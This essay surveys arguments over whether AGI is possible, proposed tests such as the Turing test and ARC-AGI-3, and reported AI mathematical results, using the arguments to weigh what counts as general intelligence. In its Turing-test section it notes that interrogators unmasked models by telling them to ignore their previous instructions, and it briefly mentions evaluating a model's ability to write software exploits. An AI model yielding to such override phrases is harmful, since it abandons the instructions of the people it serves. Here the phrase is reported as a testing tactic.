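The fraction is the score from random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some power of *n*.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a power of *n*. Intractable problems quickly become impractical to solve as *n* grows. If *n* is 100, then *n*² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

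They prove this by showing that a fast solution would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a solver receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the problem is intractable, so no such method can exist. As Guerzhoy notes, results of this kind rely on widely believed but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, the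 conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it properly. They conclude that AGI is not inevitable.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is mistaken about where the examples come from. They describe a problem in which Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn efficiently from every such source, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

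Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Cryptographers design hash functions to scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern, but no one has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if "human behaviour" were replaced by the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then show that machines cannot learn even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, let alone classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012.

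The problem is clearer given how low a standard Dr Ingenia has to meet. Language models predict the next word of a human text far more accurately than chance. The theorem is about how difficulty grows, so no single success can refute it, but even this success would be surprising if human language were one of the hard sources.

Someone might still repair the proof, but Guerzhoy says that this would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least a proof that some interesting part of it cannot be learned. One candidate for such a part is people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. But human working memory is small, and learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps that people write down. A repaired proof would also have to consider a learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to look for some patterns before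 others. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their bias suits natural images. These points do not prove that a machine can learn to be like a human, and Guerzhoy does not claim that they do.

A further objection, from Guerzhoy, is that if no physical process can produce human-level language users in a realistic time, then their evolution on Earth was exponentially unlikely, unless P = NP. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. That reply would leave the theorem intact, but it would also mean that human-level intelligence can arise without learning from such examples.

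The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a less formal argument about intractability. To act sensibly, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs an action affects, and this "frame problem" is intractable in general. But people do not always solve it exactly either, so a machine that used good shortcuts and sometimes made mistakes would be in the same position.

### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

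Another objection is that no machine can have general intelligence because nothing can. It is usually based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose each day is either sunny or rainy, and two learners see the weather on two days and have to predict the third. One always predicts the same weather as the day before, and the other always predicts the opposite.

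| First two days | "Same" is right if the third day is | "Opposite" is right if the third day is |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | Sunny | Rainy |
| Sun, rain | Rainy | Sunny |
| Rain, sun | Sunny | Rainy |
| Rain, rain | Rainy | Sunny |

There are eight possible three-day sequences, and each learner is right about four of them. Any other rule would also get four, because every pair of days has two possible continuations and a learner can choose only one. The theorem gives all eight sequences equal weight, but in the real world some are more likely than others. In a place where weather tends to persist, for example, the first learner will do better. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists the no-free-lunch theorems alongside "free lunch" results, which cover settings where some methods do have an overall advantage.

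*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the definition of AGI. It defines a system as generally intelligent only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computing and other resources. Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI for one choice of task frequencies and not for another. To prove this, he takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and lets only the first come up, or only the second. He concludes that calling a system AGI without specifying the tasks is undefined rather than false, and that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors".

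This is a fair complaint about many announcements, but it does not show that AGI is impossible, because anyone can specify which abilities count and how much. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list ten abilities and give each a weight. How well a person does also depends on which tasks are chosen. Someone who copes well with ordinary life would fail if every task were to multiply twenty-digit numbers in a second.

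Majumdar also says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but his theorem shows less than that. If the definition lets a system fail on 5% of tasks, the theorem applies only to changes of more than 5%. A system that fails on 1% of tasks could lose its status after a change of about 4%, and only a system already close to the limit would lose it after a tiny change. His proof that no system can be robust against every disturbance has a similar gap, because its last step works only if the definition allows no failures.

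Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the same question in December 2025. LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we cannot imagine the problems we are unable to grasp. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

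LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, and supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the number of possible signals, *P*, is 2 to the power of a million, which has about 300,000 digits. There are 2ᴾ possible visual tasks that give a yes or no for each signal. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ possible settings, so it can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of those tasks.

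The calculation shows that brains are not universal, but almost all of the tasks it counts are patternless lists of answers that nobody would need to learn. It also applies to every brain and every computer of realistic size, so it cannot show that machines must fall short of people. LeCun himself expects machines to reach human level eventually. He and Hassabis disagree about whether human intelligence should be called "general", which is a separate question from whether a machine can have it.

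### Bodies and needs

Someone can accept a list of human tasks as the standard and still doubt that a machine without a human kind of life could do them. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) cites Francisco Varela and Andy Clark to support the view that physical interaction with the world shapes intelligence in ways that are hard to model on a computer. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence. One is that a system's symbols must be connected to something other than more symbols, as human concepts are connected to the things they refer to when people handle those things.

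If a body is all that is missing, engineers can provide one. Robots have cameras, limbs and sensors, so this argument applies to programs trained only on text, not to machines in general. Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that much practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. But a robot can produce its own data by trying, falling over and adjusting, much as a child learns to ride a bicycle without studying a written record of balance.

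A body might also matter because living things have needs and feelings. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, argues that felt experience is essential to the kind of independence people show when solving new problems. This is hard to test, because if a machine worked independently for months in unfamiliar circumstances, a defender could say either that it had feelings or that its independence was of the wrong kind. To make the claim testable, a defender would have to specify in advance something that a machine without feelings will fail to do.

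Humans are the only example of general intelligence that anyone has studied, so it is also hard to know which human features are necessary for it. People born blind learn to use colour words sensibly, and people born without limbs reason normally, so no particular sense or limb seems essential. But all of them have living bodies, and only a machine could show what happens without one. Bakshi accepts the single-example problem and offers five predictions, each with a type of benchmark and a result that would count against the prediction.

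TechTalks' *To create AGI, we need a new theory of intelligence* (2021) lists theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, among the advantages that a body gives a brain. This claim has been partly tested. Bakshi describes a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 models, which have no bodies, did at least as well as people on most theory-of-mind tasks, though they were worse at recognising a faux pas. In another 2024 study, by Shapira and colleagues, language models did much worse when the researchers reworded such tasks to trip them up. If newer models without bodies did well however the tasks were worded, that would be good evidence that theory of mind does not require a body.

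Raghavachary, a researcher quoted by TechTalks, says that an AGI without a body would have to "fake" its understanding of people and the world. He may be right that it would lack real understanding, but as with Searle's Chinese room, that would not limit what the machine could do.

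## Tests of general intelligence and how current systems score

Researchers need tests to tell how close today's machines are to human ability, and they have proposed dozens. The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, compared many of these tests in September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had announced AGI without naming a test. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that none of the tests is generally accepted.

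### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a three-party version of Turing's game. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, while both tried to seem human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid volunteers from the recruitment site Prolific took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned, so the machine competed against an ordinary participant in each of the 1,023 games.

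If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person, they would choose the machine as the human in half of the games. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, over the real person in 73% of its games. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

Interrogators who simply guessed would also produce a score near 50%. To rule this out, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in only 23% of its games, some because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They picked GPT-4o, an older language model, in 21%, so they could usually spot a weak opponent.

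GPT-4.5 and Llama were told to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly kept replies under five words. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. Jones and Bergen picked the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so they might deserve some of the credit. They reply that a developer could train a model to behave this way by default. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, since they were right about 64% of the time.

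The three-party Turing test is harder for a machine than the version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where each interrogator talked to a single witness. Those interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

Passing the Turing test shows that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short chat. It is weaker evidence of intelligence, because interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. They were better at spotting the machine when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it did not know something, so a model has to hide much of its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly measures how humanlike a machine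 seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to win it. They suggest making the test harder with longer games and expert interrogators.

### Ten abilities and one total

The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues tests intelligence more directly, using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. It tests the narrower skills within each of ten broad abilities separately, because a system can sometimes use one strong ability to make up for a weak one on a broad task. The AGI score is the sum of the points for all ten abilities, which count equally, and is set so that a well-educated adult scores 100.

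A score of 100 would show breadth only in the domains the framework tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the framework leaves out six physical or sensory domains from the psychological theory behind it, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. A machine could therefore score 100 and still be unable to grease a car. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each task.

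The published scores are also old. The November 2026 paper on coevolution still used figures from the original framework, in which the newest model, GPT-5, scored 57. Later models have done much better on other tests, but those results can't be converted into scores under this framework.

An average can also hide a severe weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds by combining the ability scores with different exponents, *p*. For ten scores, the generalised mean is

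M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Suppose one system scores 9 on every ability, while another scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on the last. Both have an ordinary average of 9, but the first has a geometric mean of 9 and the second has a geometric mean of 0. GPT-5's geometric mean is also 0, because it scored 0 on long-term memory storage.

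The right value of *p* depends on how much other abilities can make up for a missing one, so the paper reports results for a range of values. In people, an extreme deficiency in one ability usually disrupts ordinary life. The damage to a machine may be smaller if other software can fill the gap, and such software made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical puzzle in the first test and 300 seconds in the second. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second by July 2026.

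ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how they work:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. There are no instructions, words or familiar symbols.
2. The player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The game waits, so reflexes don't matter.
3. The picture changes, and the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning.
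4. Winning opens the next level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at their first attempt. ARC Prize's frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively, but a typical person may not solve them all.

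The score rewards learning with few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human result. A machine that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more.

In a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions on each, a machine might complete the first two levels in 10 actions each, the third in 20 and the fourth in 40, but fail the fifth. Its level scores would be 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. With weights of 1 to 5, they would add up to 4 out of a possible 15, so the machine would score about 27% for the game.

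Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can compute for as long as its budget allows. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for models newer than Astra.

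| Model | Results reported | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The two right-hand columns show the same trained model, Astra, in harnesses that differ in what it retains. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

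The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right, because the harness preserves the model's own reasoning and does not supply a strategy for the games. Some other harnesses do depend on their designers' ingenuity. A team at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* treats such uneven results as evidence that scores achieved with a specially engineered harness are a poor measure of progress towards AGI.

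OpenAI had objected to the standard harness even before Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in that harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reran the model with its reasoning preserved and claimed a better result than Opus 5's. OpenAI argued that every benchmark tests a model together with its technical setup. The human players kept their memories between moves, so in this respect the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the same conditions.

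So 99.9% is the score of Astra combined with OpenAI's memory software. Customers would use that combined system, and the usual definitions of AGI don't require all of a system's abilities to be in its trained weights. But anyone who claims that "Astra" has reached human level on this test should say which system they mean. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, also reports the score of a model combined with other software. That system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a freely available model and a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules and save both the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. Frieder credits the score to the whole design rather than to any single component.

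### Why a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI

Astra's result is still impressive because it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed that level. This showed that ARC Prize was wrong to expect machines to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes that could record the turn and the player's position, direction and inventory in a single line.

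When ARC Prize launched the test, it nevertheless warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games sample only a small part of what people can learn. Someone starting a business or raising a child has no fixed rules or definite winning state. In Information Age, the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only one part of human intelligence. He doubts that any single test could cover all of it.

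### Astra on the other proposed tests

The scores OpenAI has published for Astra on many narrower tests vary widely. AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On practical work, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests operating a computer by typed commands, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software. OpenAI says each task there took about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

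None of these tests has an agreed score that would count as AGI. The older proposals are closer to pass-or-fail tests, but Astra has no direct result on several of them.

| Proposed test | What the machine must do | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | No direct result, but GPT-4.5 passed |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
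| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Passed with its reasoning preserved, 62.7% without |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Not taken, and would need a robot |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Not settled |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten tasks | Not passed |

The coffee test, which Scientific American notes is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is relevant only under some definitions of AGI. Most adults could pass it, but it is irrelevant if AGI covers only what a person can do at a computer. The employment test is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. OpenAI has a test of professional tasks called GDPval, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had not given a score for Astra.

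The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The last row of the table comes from a bet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and expects fast progress. Marcus and Brundage agreed, at odds of ten to one, on ten tasks that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of 2027:

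- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check
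- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Marcus and Brundage regard success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Accounts of Marcus's count for Astra differ. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread started by gleem, quotes him as writing when Astra appeared that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* summarizes a later response in which he credits Astra with one or two. Some of Astra's results are relevant, such as ARC-AGI-3 for the games and the Navier–Stokes work for the proofs, but the bet requires success on almost any video game and any proof, which is much more than Astra has shown.

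The threshold is also very high for a test of *human-level* intelligence. Hardly anyone can write a prize-winning book, write a prize-winning screenplay and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. A person who can do none of these could complete at most seven tasks and would fail. The consultancy Forrester similarly argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A machine could therefore fail the test despite matching a well-educated adult, and passing would require far more than that.

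### Leaked questions and tests made for people

A high score is misleading if the system has already seen the questions or many like them. ARC-AGI puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on them without mentioning the name of the test or the colour code, but the model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. A developer can also prepare a model without access to the secret questions, by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions.

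ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and different by design. Scores on the public games mean little, since ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. More elaborate systems have also reached 100%, including Tycho on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from private games, so copying public solutions can't explain them. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data.

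OpenAI tried to deal with the same problem when it tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on an existing test, ExploitBench, but the model might have learned about those software flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. New questions are a good defence against memorisation, but a model can still have practised on the same type of problem.

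Tests designed for people are also less informative when machines take them, because a machine's score is good evidence about the ability that the test measures but much weaker evidence about its other abilities. Human mental abilities tend to be correlated, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor in intelligence and can learn a lot about someone from a fairly short test. Someone who could solve nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems could almost certainly learn routine office work, but Astra scored 97.6% on those problems and only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

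The mismatch can also make a machine look worse than it is. If the software running a test discards a model's reasoning, the model has a disadvantage that no human player had. In Turing's game, the judge can identify a machine because it knows more than a person would.

### Whether the standard keeps moving

People who think AGI has arrived complain that critics respond to every pass with a harder test. ARC Prize has gone from static puzzles to games in seven years, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas. If every success only leads to another test, no result could refute the claim that AGI does not exist.

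This is a serious objection to anyone who will not say what would change their mind. It is weaker against ARC Prize, which announced in advance that a near-perfect score would not be enough, and whose launch paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". Revising a test can be reasonable when a pass shows that the test measured something narrower than its designers thought. To tell honest revision from evasion, Aguilera Briones suggests fixing the standard before looking at a system's results and declaring any later change. By that rule, Jones and Bergen's result still counts as a pass of the five-minute Turing test, even if most researchers now want something harder. The Marcus-Brundage bet also follows the rule, since it has a list, a threshold and a deadline.

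People can lower the standard for AGI as well as raise it. Forrester's first stage of AGI, which it expected between 2026 and 2030, is a system that works effectively in one domain under close supervision. A system could meet that definition with a far narrower range of abilities than a well-educated adult has.

ARC Prize could make its claim easier to test by saying when it would end the series. It could, for example, stop when its designers can no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and machines do not. That condition could be met, although failing to find such tasks might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas. Each new test would also have to remain easy for ordinary people. If most people can't produce the new ideas that ARC-AGI-4 requires, a machine could fail it and still have reached human level.

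## What AI systems have done outside tests

One of the main weaknesses of benchmarks is that test questions can leak into a model's training data. Work on unsolved problems avoids this because there are no solutions to leak. But companies choose which successes to announce, and skilled people often help produce them, so it is important to know what the machine did and what people did. The most striking results are in mathematics.

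### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε greater than zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

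On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, states that for some ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. If ε were 0.01, for example, such a set of 10¹⁰⁰ points would have at least ten of these pairs per point, and one of 10²⁰⁰ points at least a hundred.

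Lijie Chen ran the internal OpenAI model that found the proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. The paper lists no human author. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known mathematical tools, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks AI systems have an advantage because they can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people without being overwhelmed. Several experts said that proving Erdős right would have been a richer result, since such proofs usually need new ideas that apply elsewhere.

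### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

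In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on social media, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that the map can be reversed. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). That result can't be traced back to a single starting point, so the map has no inverse.

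A reader can check those two points by hand in a few minutes. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, the example is very quick to verify, but brute force was very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the counterexample independently with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

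Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the question to Alpöge, who gave it to Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* identifies this model as the one behind the discovery. Alpöge wrote that Fable had worked on the question during the football World Cup final. People chose the problem and announced the answer, and the model did the work that led to the map.

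### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. Computational Complexity reported the next day that OpenAI had written the whole argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

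A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described related progress that he and Alpöge had made. Their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI's result remains valid.

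### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is very accurate. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis limits the estimate's error to about 1.1 million.

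In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first published attempt failed, but it raised the lower bound on how many zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. TechSpot reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 copies of itself to explore approaches and check the results. The researchers mostly offered encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going". Claude then offered to write a paper and, according to Anthropic, recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings.

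On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered the work towards a setting where two ideas might be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its guide's expertise.

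The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper that explains it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge gives the reason: written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof after four checks:

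1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

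These checks make the proof far more certain than most long proofs that people have only read. They do not explain why it works.

Alpöge also took part in three of the other results in this record: the Jacobian counterexample, the rival Navier–Stokes work and a search for unusual curves. This may reflect his skill at choosing problems and guiding models, or his access to Anthropic's systems, some of which the public cannot use. But AI systems do not always need an expert guide. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of results. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to Quanta, which counted 377. Williams puts the number of significant results at 706.

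### A record that needed no new theory

AI broke a record on elliptic curves without answering the main question about them. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians want to find their rational points, where both coordinates are fractions. Simple geometric steps produce new rational points from known ones. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of rational points. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points, while one of rank 2 needs two starting points, because neither generates the other's family.

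Mathematicians took 18 years to raise the record for a curve's rank from 28 to 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with an internal version of Claude, found a curve of rank at least 30 and, three days later, one of rank at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, although both know the field well.

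Epoch AI set the rank-30 problem as a challenge for AI in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, and hoped that a solution would come from "a useful new idea". But according to Quanta's November 2026 report on the race, the AI-assisted searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. In October, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li raised the record to at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points on their curve, which theHigherGeometer (2026) describes as the only known example of its rank.

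Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding one more curve cannot settle the question. Proving that there is no limit would require an argument that covers infinitely many ranks. AI has proved other general theorems, so finding individual curves here is not evidence that it can't find such a proof. But the example does show that a record can be broken without progress on the underlying problem.

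### How METR measures software work

METR tries to measure how long a task an AI system can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in programming, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

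Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of roughly an hour, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may have needed only minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, a quarter as long. The curve is symmetrical on a scale where each step doubles the task length, so it implies a success rate of about 20% at four hours.

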